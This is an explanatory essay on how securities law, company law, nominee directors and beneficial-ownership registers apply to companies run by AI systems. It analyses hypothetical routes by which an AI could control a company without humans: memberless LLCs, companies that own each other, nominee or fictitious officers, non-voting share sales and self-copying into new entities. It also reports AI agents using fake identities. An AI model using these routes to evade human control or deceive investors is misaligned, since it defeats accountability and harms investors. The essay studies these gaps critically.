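# How securities law constrains fundraising by companies that an AI controls

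## What securities law asks of anyone who raises money

Securities law governs how companies raise money from investors. In the United States it is based on the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the sale of new shares, bonds and similar investments, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which mainly covers later trading in them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules and enforces both acts. Congress wrote the acts with human-run companies in mind, where officers sign the documents, directors are responsible for them, and courts can punish those who lie.

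An AI-controlled entity is a company or other legal entity whose decisions are made by an AI system, regardless of who its documents name. Like any start-up, it may want to raise money from investors. How much the law restricts this depends on details such as which documents need a human signature and whether anyone checks who is actually in control.

### Why an AI would want investors

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI agents need resources whatever their goals, because any plan requires money, energy and, above all, computing power, without which an AI cannot run. The paper calls this the "resource constraint thesis". The thesis gives a reason to expect that a capable AI with lasting goals would want money, but does not address how the AI might get it.

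A company can get money by selling a service to customers. This is not a sale of securities, so the Securities Act does not apply, but it is slow. An AI running a small online business that clears $600,000 a year would need more than eight years to save $5 million. Selling shares might raise the same sum within months, and the company would not have to pay ordinary shareholders back by any set date.

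Arbel and colleagues propose that lawmakers create a new kind of entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation", which identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. They note that Delaware, whose law governs many American corporations, requires directors to be natural persons, meaning human beings. Until lawmakers create this new entity, an AI seeking outside capital has to use the existing kinds.

### Register or find an exemption

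The definition of a security in the U.S. Code's *Securities and Trust Indentures* includes notes, stock, bonds, options and profit-sharing certificates. It also includes the "investment contract", roughly an arrangement in which buyers put in money and expect profit from the efforts of others. Token sales come under the Act mostly as investment contracts. An issuer is "every person who issues or proposes to issue any security", so a company can be an issuer before it has sold anything.

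The central rule is Section 5 of the Securities Act, codified under the heading *Prohibitions relating to interstate commerce and the mails*. Nobody may use the mails or any means of interstate communication to sell a security unless a registration statement, a full disclosure document that the issuer files with the SEC, is in effect. Before filing, the issuer may not offer the security either, although a younger company with less than $1 billion in yearly revenue (a threshold that the SEC adjusts for inflation) may sound out large institutional investors. Between filing and the effective date, the issuer may make offers, subject to rules on what a written prospectus contains, but it may not sell.

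A company can easily make an offer without meaning to, because Congress defined "offer" to include every attempt to dispose of a security for value and every solicitation of an offer to buy one. If an AI agent emails ten thousand strangers an invitation to buy shares in its company, the company has made ten thousand offers. Unless it has already filed a registration statement or has an exemption that permits such advertising, it has broken Section 5 even if nobody replies.

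Every offer and sale of securities must either be registered or rely on an available exemption, according to the SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024). Registration is expensive, so most young companies look for an exemption, which lets an issuer sell without registration on stated conditions, such as a cap on the amount or a limit on who may buy.

The ban on fraud applies even to offerings that are exempt from registration. Section 17(a) of the Act (*Fraudulent interstate transactions*) covers "any person in the offer or sale of any securities". In *SEC v. Cal-Am Corp.* (1978), a federal court in California held that even if the sales were private offerings, that would be a defence only to the claim that the defendants had failed to register, not to the fraud claims.

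An AI-controlled company has an obvious temptation to lie about who is in charge. Its investor documents might say that a human chief executive runs the business when a model makes every decision and the human signs what it produces. A court could well find that misleading, even if the offering were exempt from registration. Punishing anyone may be harder, because fraud claims commonly require proof of somebody's state of mind.

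### Who counts as a "person"

Section 5 and the fraud ban both apply to a "person". Congress defined that word as "an individual, a corporation, a partnership, an association, a joint-stock company, a trust", an unincorporated organisation or a government. Every entry is a human being or some kind of organisation, and software is not on the list. The U.S. Code applies these definitions "unless the context otherwise requires", which leaves judges a little room to depart from them, but it is hard to imagine a court treating a program as a person.

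An AI system therefore cannot itself be an issuer, but a corporation it controls can, because the definition covers corporations regardless of who makes their decisions. The corporation issues the shares and owes the duties. The AI's control becomes an obstacle under more detailed rules that require a director, a signature or a background check.

Section 5 would be harder to apply if an AI skipped the company and sold tokens straight from a digital wallet. One could argue that no "person" had sold anything, so nobody had broken Section 5. But the section covers anyone who sells "directly or indirectly", which fits a developer who releases a program to do the selling. People who own or steer the venture together might also count as an unincorporated organisation. A court would probably read the law broadly if some human profits from the sale, but would have much less basis for doing so if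 none does.

### Three questions to ask of every route

Some requirements can be met only by a natural person, some by any legal person (an entity that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name), and some, in practice, by a name on a form. Delaware requires directors to be human, but the definition of an issuer includes legal persons. If no official compares a signature with an identity document, any name will do in practice. The law may well require a real human to sign, and inventing one would be fraud, but without verification the requirement stops only those willing to obey it.

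*The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* (Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg) lists review by SEC staff and due diligence by underwriters, the banks that sell the issue, among the existing safeguards in registered offerings. A crowdfunding issuer has to go through a registered broker or an online funding portal, and if it wants to raise as much as $5 million, it also needs an auditor. Third parties like these are called gatekeepers because the offering cannot go ahead without their cooperation. They can ask for things that are not on any form, such as a meeting with the chief executive. In a private placement, which is a sale to selected investors, most of the checking is left to the buyers, who may choose not to do it.

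The usual notice for a private placement, Form D, is due within 15 days after the first sale, according to the SEC. By then, an AI-controlled company could have spent the proceeds on computing time and have little left to return to investors. That is a reason to rely more on checks made before the money arrives than on later ones, at least where the company has no officer whom the threat of punishment could deter.

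### The Example company

The Example company is a hypothetical American business that sells bookkeeping software online and clears the $600,000 a year assumed above. It has never sold securities, and nobody connected with it has a record of financial offences. An AI system sets its prices, writes its code, hires its contractors and decides what it spends. The company now wants to raise $5 million from outside investors to buy computing capacity.

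The company comes in three variants. In the one called Informed officer, a human chief executive knows that the AI is in control and accepts responsibility for what the company does. In Nominee officer, a human holds the title and signs, but does not decide, or does not even know who decides. In No human officer, no human holds any office or signs anything. (Whether company law allows such an entity at all is a separate matter, and a Delaware corporation, with its human directors, would not do.)

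Section 5 applies to all three variants. Each is an issuer if it is a legal person, and each must register or find an exemption and tell investors the truth. The variants differ when a rule also applies to a human being. The company with an informed officer can comply honestly. The company with a nominee officer can comply on paper, and whether that is enough depends on how closely anyone checks. The company with no human officer either fails to comply or has to make up a fictitious one.

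The Example company wants to raise $5 million. That is the most a company may raise by crowdfunding in twelve months, so the amount alone does not rule out any of the main routes, but it is nearly fourteen times the average for crowdfunding offerings. *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Raises Prospect Of $20 Million Crowdfunding Limit* (2026), by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, cites SEC Chairman Paul Atkins for that average, which is about $364,000 across more than 9,800 offerings.

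### The routes and their limits

The requirements depend largely on whether the buyers are accredited investors, whom the rules treat as able to bear the risk. An individual usually qualifies with a yearly income of $200,000 ($300,000 together with a spouse) or a net worth above $1 million, as The Legal 500 reports in *SEC Proposes Rule Changes And Seeks Comments On Additional Accredited Investor Pathways* (2026). On 30 September 2026 the SEC proposed extending accredited status to people who pass an exam or hold certain professional credentials.

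Other limits may change too. The crowdfunding cap was still $5 million in early November 2026. Gesmer Updegrove stresses that the $20 million cap under discussion was a small-business forum's recommendation, not a rule the SEC had proposed. In May the SEC proposed making registered offerings faster and cheaper. Public comment closed on 27 July, and the National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform* describes the proposal's adoption as uncertain.

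The proposal most relevant to an AI-controlled issuer is Regulation Crypto Assets, which the SEC put forward on 18 August 2026, with comments due on 20 October (Mondaq, *A Step Towards Clarity*, 2026). It covers sales of tokens that are not themselves securities but come with a promise of managerial work that should bring the buyer a profit. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes two exemptions, one for up to $5 million over four years and another, modelled on the existing Regulation A, with tiers of $20 million and $75 million in any twelve months. A company using the larger exemption would file its disclosure with the SEC, while one using the smaller would publish it on its own website (Covington, *Regulation Crypto Assets*, 2026), which an AI can do without human help.

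The table omits that proposal and lists the main routes in force in November 2026. The American caps and buyer limits come mostly from the SEC's *Overview of Amended Capital-Raising Exemptions*. The SEC also lists Rule 504, for up to $10 million in twelve months, and offerings within a single state. Both leave state registration requirements in place, so a state regulator may review an offering that the SEC does not. The last row falls under the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation and concerns tokens that are not pegged to a currency or other assets.

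| Route | Cap | Permitted buyers | Review before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered public offering | None | Anyone | Yes, normally by SEC staff for a new issuer |
| Private placement, Rule 506(b), no public advertising | None | Accredited investors, plus up to 35 sophisticated others in 90 days | No; notice to the SEC after the first sale |
| Private placement, Rule 506(c), advertising allowed | None | Accredited investors only, whose status the issuer must take steps to verify | No; notice to the SEC after the first sale |
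| Regulation Crowdfunding | $5 million in 12 months | Anyone, with investment limits for the non-accredited | No SEC approval; a registered broker or funding portal must host the offering |
| Regulation A, Tier 1 | $20 million in 12 months | Anyone | Yes, by SEC staff; state rules also apply |
| Regulation A, Tier 2 | $75 million in 12 months | Anyone, with investment limits for most non-accredited buyers | Yes, by SEC staff |
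| Offshore sale, Regulation S | None | Buyers outside the United States | No SEC review; local law may require one |
| EU public token offer | None | Anyone | No prior approval; the offeror notifies a national authority first |

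## Companies without human members or directors

To issue securities, a company with no human officer needs a legal form that can exist without a human owner, director or signatory. In the United States, state law determines which forms exist and what each requires. A corporation, the usual form for a business that sells shares to the public, normally has a board of directors. A private contract sets most of the internal organisation of a limited liability company (LLC), and legal scholars have used that freedom to design companies with no people in them.

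### Human directors

Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires directors to be human, which keeps both AIs and other companies off the board. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argues that a corporation can avoid this rule by having no board. Under Section 141(a), a board manages every corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. LoPucki, a law professor, tried this by forming BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it instead. The Delaware Secretary of State granted the charter.

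An official accepted the charter for filing, but a judge might still disagree in a dispute with shareholders. Other corporate law scholars read Section 141(a) as making the board optional, so the argument is serious. If the argument is right, even a Delaware corporation can operate without humans.

The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state statutes, allows much the same thing. Shareholders, which can be companies, may agree to eliminate the board. Whoever takes over the board's powers also takes on the directors' liability, but a company can fill that role too.

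Section 155 of the UK Companies Act requires at least one human director, but LoPucki sees two ways to make that director powerless. The AI could appoint two companies as additional directors to outvote the human, or it could tie the human's seat to an office in a parent company and replace the office-holder at will.

### Bayern's LLC with no members

An LLC's owners are called members, and the contract that governs it is the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps by which a human could leave an LLC in the hands of software. For the Example company they would be:

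1. A founder files the formation papers and becomes the only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the AI's hardware and any intellectual property in the system.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The AI does not become a legal person, and the company owns it like any other property. Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that only a person can be a principal or an agent, so the AI could not represent the company as an employee does. Bayern's method avoids this problem because the operating agreement itself gives the AI's decisions legal effect. If the company needs an agent, for instance to defend a lawsuit, it can hire a human lawyer.

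The main dispute is about the fourth step. Matthew Scherer, who has written several essays against the idea, argues that an LLC cannot survive the loss of its last member. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that this definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the same statute describes situations in which an LLC without members does not dissolve. Virginia lets an LLC start without members and sets no default time limit. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, another template for state law, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change.

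Bayern has the better argument on the definition, but the time limit is more of a problem for him. One reason the drafters allowed LLCs without members was to permit "shelf" companies, which their creators form in advance for later use. Bayern accepts that these differ from a company that software runs indefinitely. A judge might let a founder extend the 90 days to a year, but not forever.

Bayern also points out that dissolution does not end an LLC immediately. It begins a period of winding up, which can last for years. During that time the company can still sue and sell its property, possibly with the algorithm still in charge. That may be enough for a company that owns a house, but it is not much use to the Example company, because few investors would put $5 million into a business that has to close.

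### Companies that own each other

A founder worried about the fourth step can form two companies, LLC A and LLC B, give both an operating agreement that defers to the AI, have each admit the other as a member, and then leave both. Each company's only member is then the other LLC, which is a legal person. LoPucki doubts that the statutes permit an LLC with no members, but he accepts that this pair, which he calls a "dyad", satisfies them. The dyad is therefore safer than a single LLC for an issuer with no human in it.

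Bayern also describes how to keep human members while denying them control. In his most extreme example, a founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no. Four supporters of the project could achieve a similar result by agreeing that no one may interfere with the algorithm unless all four consent. A sole member who stays on as a favour is less reliable, because by default that person can rewrite the agreement and take the company's money.

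Selling ordinary membership interests makes it harder for the AI to keep control, because the buyers become members and may get a vote. To stay in charge, it would do better to sell loan notes, or interests that carry a share of the profits but no vote. Bayern notes that North Carolina's statute distinguishes a member from an "economic interest owner". Investors would probably pay less for an interest without a vote, particularly if the company had no human manager to complain to, so the AI might have to choose between more money and more control.

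### Whether a court would intervene

Bayern imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours sue because they object to living near a robot. He asks what wrong they have suffered, and whether a court would give the house back to the seller and let the seller keep the price. He also argues that only one state has to accept the structure, because courts elsewhere leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed.

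The example is less convincing for a company that has sold securities. Unlike the neighbours, an investor whose interest becomes worthless has lost money and has good reason to ask whether the company validly existed when it sold that interest. Bayern deliberately leaves aside whether software-run companies would make fraud too hard to police, a question that may matter more to investors than whether the LLC is valid.

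### Other countries

Bayern's method relies on unusually permissive American statutes. LoPucki looked at eight foreign jurisdictions and found them generally less accommodating. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders from the start, though these could be other companies. The table gives his findings as of 2018 for the type of entity he judged most open to AI control in each jurisdiction.

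| Entity | Humans required | Can the entities own each other in a circle? |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Yes |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company (United Arab Emirates) | None | Weakly prohibited |
| United Kingdom company | One director | No |
| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | Yes |
| German GmbH | One director | Yes |
| Japanese LLC | One representative | Yes |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | Yes |
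| Swiss LLC | One managing director | No |

Even where the law requires a human, that person may have little to do. Indian law makes the designated partners responsible for filings and liable for penalties, but does not require them to run the business. Swiss law is stricter and gives managing directors a duty of overall management that they cannot give up. A Chinese company's supervisor has a fixed three-year term, whereas in most of the other countries the owners can replace the human representative at any time.

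### Wyoming's decentralized organizations

Wyoming has gone further than most states in giving software a role in company law. In 2021 it passed a supplement to its LLC act for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members coordinate through blockchain programs called smart contracts. The original law allowed a DAO to be "algorithmically managed" if its smart contracts could be updated. The legislature amended it in 2022 to give management to the members, either alone or together with smart contracts. American CryptoFed, a Wyoming DAO, tried to register its tokens with the SEC.

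Wyoming's amended law suits a company in which humans and software share control, but gives less support to one with no humans. A DAO's members might be other companies, as in Bayern's pair of companies, but the founder would then be relying more on the general flexibility of LLC law than on Wyoming's additions.

In 2024 Wyoming created a second form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, which must have at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. That makes it a poor fit for the Example company, whose investors would expect a share of the profits.

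### LoPucki's warning

Bayern and LoPucki agree that companies without humans are probably possible, but disagree about whether that is a good thing. Bayern has argued that such a company can do little that an AI could not already do with the help of one willing human. LoPucki answers that the human makes a difference, because even an unscrupulous person would refuse to do some things, and prosecutors can threaten that person with prison. An AI can also copy itself into new companies, which take only an hour to form in some places, so a court that seizes one company's assets leaves the others untouched.

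He also thinks that a company gives an AI an identity it could not otherwise get honestly. An AI that wanted to open a bank account or lease an office on its own would have to pretend to be human, which is fraud, but it can do both in a company's name.

LoPucki expects AI-controlled companies to do best in crime, because they are harder to catch than people and cannot be punished as people are. He predicts this from incentives, not from actual cases. An AI can also use a company for ordinary business, such as selling bookkeeping software. His point about punishment is more persuasive, because there may be nobody to prosecute if an AI-controlled issuer cheats its investors.

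He is more doubtful that such a company could sell shares on public markets. Investors expect reputable directors, so a company without a board might find no buyers. An AI that controlled a majority of the shares might be able to recruit such directors, since large public companies typically paid them $200,000 to $400,000 a year. But an entity that owns or controls more than 5 percent of a public company must disclose its identity and voting power. The AI is not a person, so nobody would have to name it, but a controlling shareholder with no human behind it would attract suspicion. Using human stand-ins who falsely claimed to control the votes would be securities fraud.

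### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI in 2024.

These laws would not obviously stop Bayern's method, because it doesn't require a state to treat the AI as a person. The LLC is the legal person, and the AI is its property. A state that wanted to prevent such companies would have to regulate who may control them. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, came closer to doing that because it would also have barred an AI from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. But even that ban might not cover an AI that gave the orders without holding any title.

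### Proposals to let AI run companies openly

Arbel and colleagues propose the Algorithmic Corporation, a company owned by humans and run by AI. It could act only by using a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then give limited permissions to other AIs. A contract that an AI signed without the certificate would not bind the company.

The main purpose is to tell AI agents apart. The certificate would connect each action to a human owner, which the paper calls "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means picking out an AI agent with stable goals of its own, so that the law can reward or punish it. Arbel and colleagues expect this to emerge over time. An Algorithmic Corporation would own the money and computing power that its AIs need, so its managers would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Corporations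 that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Thin identity would follow from the design, but the emergence of thick identity is a prediction that depends on AIs being able to judge one another's goals or on badly run companies failing before they do much harm.

Investors would benefit from such a company's legal form because it would show who was in charge. The responsibility of its owners would need more thought. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners could be held responsible when they could reasonably have prevented harm. A founder might accept that risk, but someone who invested $500 would probably want a clear promise that only owners with real control could be held responsible.

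In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (*Northwestern University Law Review*, 2024), Rhee would go further and make the AI itself a legal person. He assumes that AI will eventually have self-awareness, agency and general intelligence comparable to a human's. Such an AI could manage a firm in its own right, which he argues would create more economic value than using it as a tool.

Rhee is enthusiastic about AI managers but advises against letting an AI direct a corporation. He reads current law as requiring humans to manage corporations while letting legal persons manage other kinds of firm, and he thinks lawmakers should keep that division. He would confine AI managers to private firms that are not corporations, because corporations affect the rest of society more. His proposal would therefore not let an AI direct a corporation that sells shares to the public. He also discusses federal registration,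 capital requirements and rules for removing AI managers.

His proposal also depends on a kind of AI that may never exist, or that people may not recognise if it does. Arbel and colleagues avoid this problem because their case for giving AIs legal incentives does not depend on whether the AIs are conscious.

### The three variants under company law

The Example company with an informed officer can use any of these forms if the officer fills whatever post the law reserves for a human. A director must act in what he or she believes to be the company's best interests, as LoPucki notes, so an officer who promised always to obey the AI could breach that duty. It would be safer to let the AI run the business while the officer kept the power to refuse.

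The company can formally meet the same requirements by appointing a nominee officer. LoPucki describes an established trade in nominee directors who follow instructions, and an AI could hire one as easily as a human owner can.

Without a human officer, the company could probably exist as a pair of American LLCs or as a Cayman Islands LLC. It could also be a Delaware corporation without a board if LoPucki is right about Section 141(a). According to his survey, it would need to appoint at least one human to lawfully take any of the listed British, German, Swiss, Japanese, Indian or Chinese forms. But a company formed in one country can do business in almost any other, so a founder who could not form the company in London could form it in the Cayman Islands and still sell bookkeeping software to British customers.

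## Nominee directors, formation agents and ownership registers

A law that requires a company to have a human director achieves little if someone will take the job for a small fee and ask no questions. People already sell this service to each other, which is a serious objection to relying on such laws to restrain an AI-controlled company.

In December 2009 Thai special forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. Investigators traced the shipment to SP Trading, a company whose only director was Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who had worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. Findley, Nielson and Sharman report in *Global Shell Games* that a New Zealand firm that set up companies for clients had paid her fifteen dollars for each document she signed. She directed scores of other companies and apparently knew nothing about the weapons. A court convicted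 her on 74 counts of giving a false address and soon let her go. The people behind the shipment were still unknown when the book appeared.

An AI could use a director like Zhang, who closely resembles the Example company's nominee officer, in the same way. The objection is strongest where the law requires only that a human hold the role. A hired stranger is less useful if that person must also prove their identity, understand the business or be liable for its debts.

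### Formation agents and their clients

Formation agents, which researchers call corporate service providers, register companies for clients and sometimes sell ones they formed earlier. Registering a company can take a few hours and cost a few hundred dollars. Many also supply an address. Findley and colleagues describe a small house in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that was the official address of 2,000 companies, each with its own mailbox.

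Most of this is lawful. A shell company, which has no employees or products, can hold shares in other businesses, limit its owner's liability or give two partners a neutral vehicle for a joint venture. Findley and colleagues see few if any good reasons for a shell company to be anonymous, but even anonymity was often legal. New Zealand law at the time let a company name a single nominee director and keep its owners secret, so most of what Zhang's employer did was legal there.

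A nominee director holds the post on somebody else's behalf. Investment funds often appoint nominees by putting their own employees on the boards of companies they have invested in. Other nominees only lend their names. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) write in *Anonymous shell companies* that these nominees carry out a director's duties only formally in a shell company, because there is no business to manage.

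The Example company has a business, so an auditor or investor who asked a few questions in a meeting could soon expose a nominee chief executive who knew nothing about it. The nominee's ignorance would be harder to detect from a form.

### What a nominee remains responsible for

A director who promises to follow orders still has a director's duties. Under the UK Companies Act 2006, every director must exercise independent judgment, and nominees have no general exemption. American courts have also held directors liable for inattention. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), the New Jersey Supreme Court held a director's estate liable after her sons took clients' money out of the family's reinsurance brokerage, even though she had played almost no part in running it.

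A nominee who signs whatever an AI produces therefore risks a lawsuit even without lying. Criminal punishment is less likely, because it often depends on what the person knew. The New Zealand court released Zhang once it was clear she had known of no other crimes. This reliance on knowledge gives anyone who hires a nominee for a bad purpose a reason to keep the nominee ignorant, and it makes the threat of prison a weaker safeguard.

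British law also recognises "shadow directors", people whose instructions the board usually follows. The concept lets a court look past a nominee to whoever gives the orders. It fits an AI badly, because a shadow director must be a person. A court could still apply it to any human who passed on the AI's instructions or told the AI what instructions to give.

### The Global Shell Games experiment

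International standards require formation agents to find out who their customers really are. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents do so. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 agents in about 180 countries, according to Zimmerman's summary of the research, *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. Each email requested a confidential company and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. If an agent's reply ignored the question about documents, the researchers asked again.

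The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the agent required a certified copy of photo identification, such as a notarised passport page. They counted it as partly compliant if the agent accepted an uncertified copy, and as non-compliant if the agent offered a company without requiring any identification.

Among the agents that replied, 48 percent did not demand proper identification, including 22 percent that asked for none. The other 52 percent includes agents that refused the business. A later breakdown in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) shows four groups of similar size: about a quarter of the agents that replied wanted certified identification, about a quarter accepted an uncertified copy, slightly fewer wanted nothing, and the rest refused. Most agents never answered, so 8.7 percent of all approaches led to a non-compliant offer.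 A customer would have had to approach about 11 agents, on average, to get one.

The researchers also randomly varied the emails to see what made agents more careful. In the baseline version, the customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption. Other versions mentioned the international rules or possible penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. In one version, the customer worked in government procurement in a corrupt country. In another, he came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia.

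Agents outside the United States offered a company without identification in 8.7 percent of baseline approaches and 8.9 percent of those from the apparently corrupt official. They required certified identification less often from the official, in 15.2 percent of approaches compared with 18.9 percent at baseline. The terrorism profile reduced offers without identification to 5.4 percent, but mostly because more agents did not reply. Those who replied were not noticeably stricter. Telling agents about international law made no significant difference overall, although Allred and colleagues found that agents in tax havens did respond to it.

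Agents in tax havens were generally stricter than their reputation suggests. The average customer had to approach more than 25 of them before one offered an untraceable company, compared with about 10 agents in rich OECD countries and 12 in developing countries. American agents rarely answered foreign enquiries, but of their 660 replies, 274 offered a company without identification and only 62 asked for any photo identification. Agents were somewhat stricter when an enquiry mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority.

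The experiment is unusually relevant to AI because the customers were fictitious, and an AI could produce the names, email accounts and plausible story they used. The evidence is limited because the researchers collected offers but did not buy the companies, so some agents might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

### The second round

The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 approaches and a larger pool of agents. Findley and colleagues compare the two rounds in a preliminary conference paper. The figures are percentages of all approaches and do not add up to exactly 100.

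| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification | 8.7% | 10% |

Agents did slightly worse than a decade earlier, even though governments had since tightened the rules. The researchers warn against reading much into the decline, because some agents had closed, others had opened, and the second search was more thorough. Their finding of no improvement is more reliable.

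A company that wants to raise $5 million also needs a bank account to hold the money. In a companion study, *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman requested bank accounts for shell companies. Banks, like formation agents, paid remarkably little attention to how risky the customer looked. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes banks and financial service providers as continuing "to turn a blind eye" to risky customers.

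Both rounds ended before AI systems could do much of this work unaided. Since then, formation agents may have become more suspicious of email, or AI-written emails may have become harder to tell from genuine ones. Nobody has published a third round that would show whether either change has happened.

### The international standard

The standard that these agents were supposed to follow comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It requires governments to be able to find a company's beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. FATF recommendations are not themselves binding law, but nearly every country has committed to them.

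A country can evidently have good laws on paper and formation agents who ignore them. FATF grades countries on how well they follow its recommendations, and Allred and colleagues compared those grades with how agents behaved in the first experiment. For two of the three relevant recommendations, a country's grade did not significantly predict whether its agents asked for identification. For the third, on finding beneficial owners, the grade explained less than 4 percent of the variation.

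Many governments have therefore created registers in which companies declare their beneficial owners. A register could help a regulator find the human behind a nominee, if there is a human and the company tells the truth.

### The American register

The United States built such a register and has largely abandoned it. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required companies to report their true owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury. Reporting began in 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. In March 2025 the Treasury said it would stop enforcing the Act against American citizens and companies. FinCEN then exempted them through an interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension*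 (2025).

The exemption became permanent on 14 August 2026, when FinCEN's final rule took effect. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies had filed about 15 million reports. By February 2027, FinCEN plans to delete the information it holds on Americans.

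On 27 October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the rule and stop the deletion. According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, they say that the rule exempts more than 99.9 percent of the companies that would otherwise have to report, and that Congress never gave FinCEN the power to do this. Two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, filed a separate suit in November. They argue that without the register, investigators must subpoena one bank after another to learn who is behind a shell company. The Treasury replies that reporting cost small businesses billions of dollars a year and was of little use to police.

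The Corporate Transparency Act is still law, so a later administration could bring reporting back without a new statute. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 5 October 2026, as Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) reports. The states also have a plausible case, since Congress is unlikely to have created a reporting duty and meant to let an agency exempt almost everyone from it, but the courts had not decided the question by late November.

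For now, the Example company does not have to tell FinCEN who owns it, because it is American. The old rule required companies to report individuals, so a truthful report could have named the founder without mentioning that software made every decision.

### Identity checks in Britain

For years anyone could look up a British company's directors and controllers, but Companies House, the registrar, did not verify the names. Findley and colleagues cite an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain has been making the register stricter.

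Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before they can act. Existing directors had a year-long transition. The requirement also covers "people with significant control", the British term for a company's main owners and controllers. By 11 November 2026, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House also said that better detection had stopped more than 2,700 suspicious attempts to form a company.

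The first convictions came in September 2026. Jill White had taken part in board decisions and signed accounts without verifying her identity. A court fined her £166 and her fellow director Marc Dillon £307, as Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* reports. Dillon had verified his own identity, but he knew the rule and had not taken reasonable steps to stop White from acting.

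Dillon's conviction matters more for AI-controlled companies than the size of the fines. If an AI used an invented person as a director alongside a real one, the real director could commit an offence by letting the invented one act. An unverified director's acts are generally valid, according to Gateley Legal's *Directors Prosecuted For Failing To Verify Their Identity* (2026), so the company would probably still have to keep its promises to investors.

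The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents had used fake identities. Identity verification addresses that problem well if the checks work. It does much less about nominees, because it confirms that a director exists without showing whether the director makes any decisions. Lu Zhang, for example, could have passed because she was a real person with real documents.

### Registers in the European Union

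EU countries keep beneficial ownership registers too, but most people can no longer search them freely. In *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened them to the public, because it interfered too much with privacy and the protection of personal data. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering package keeps the registers and gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating financial crime.

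The EU also requires its members to let founders form private limited companies online. This is convenient for honest businesses, but it means a founder may never meet an official. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Andres Knobel writes that the 2024 package includes a commitment to publish guidelines by 2027 on how banks should check customers remotely. Knobel researches beneficial ownership for the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, and has written more directly than most about companies that an AI controls.

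### Who owns a company that an AI runs?

Knobel's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (Tax Justice Network, 2025) starts with humans who use AI to invent false identities or to form companies in bulk. These cases worry Knobel, but they do not change the definition of a beneficial owner, because a human is still in control. The same is true when two companies own each other. If John sets up both, runs their bank accounts and signs their contracts, he is the beneficial owner even though no human appears in the chain of shareholders.

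Simple automation does not make it harder to identify who controls a company. A founder who writes a program to buy gold below one price and sell it above another still controls the company, much as a person who sets up a trust can leave instructions for it. Knobel considers the case difficult when an AI makes decisions that even its developers cannot predict or control. A founder with no technical background may have paid for the AI and then had no influence over what the company did. Knobel doubts that such a founder could reasonably count as the owner on the basis of control, although the law might simply name the founder as owner because they own the shares.

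He may give up on control too early. A founder who could switch off or replace the AI has a good deal of control even without ever using that power. His argument works better for the structures Bayern designed, in which the founder leaves or the members cannot overrule the software.

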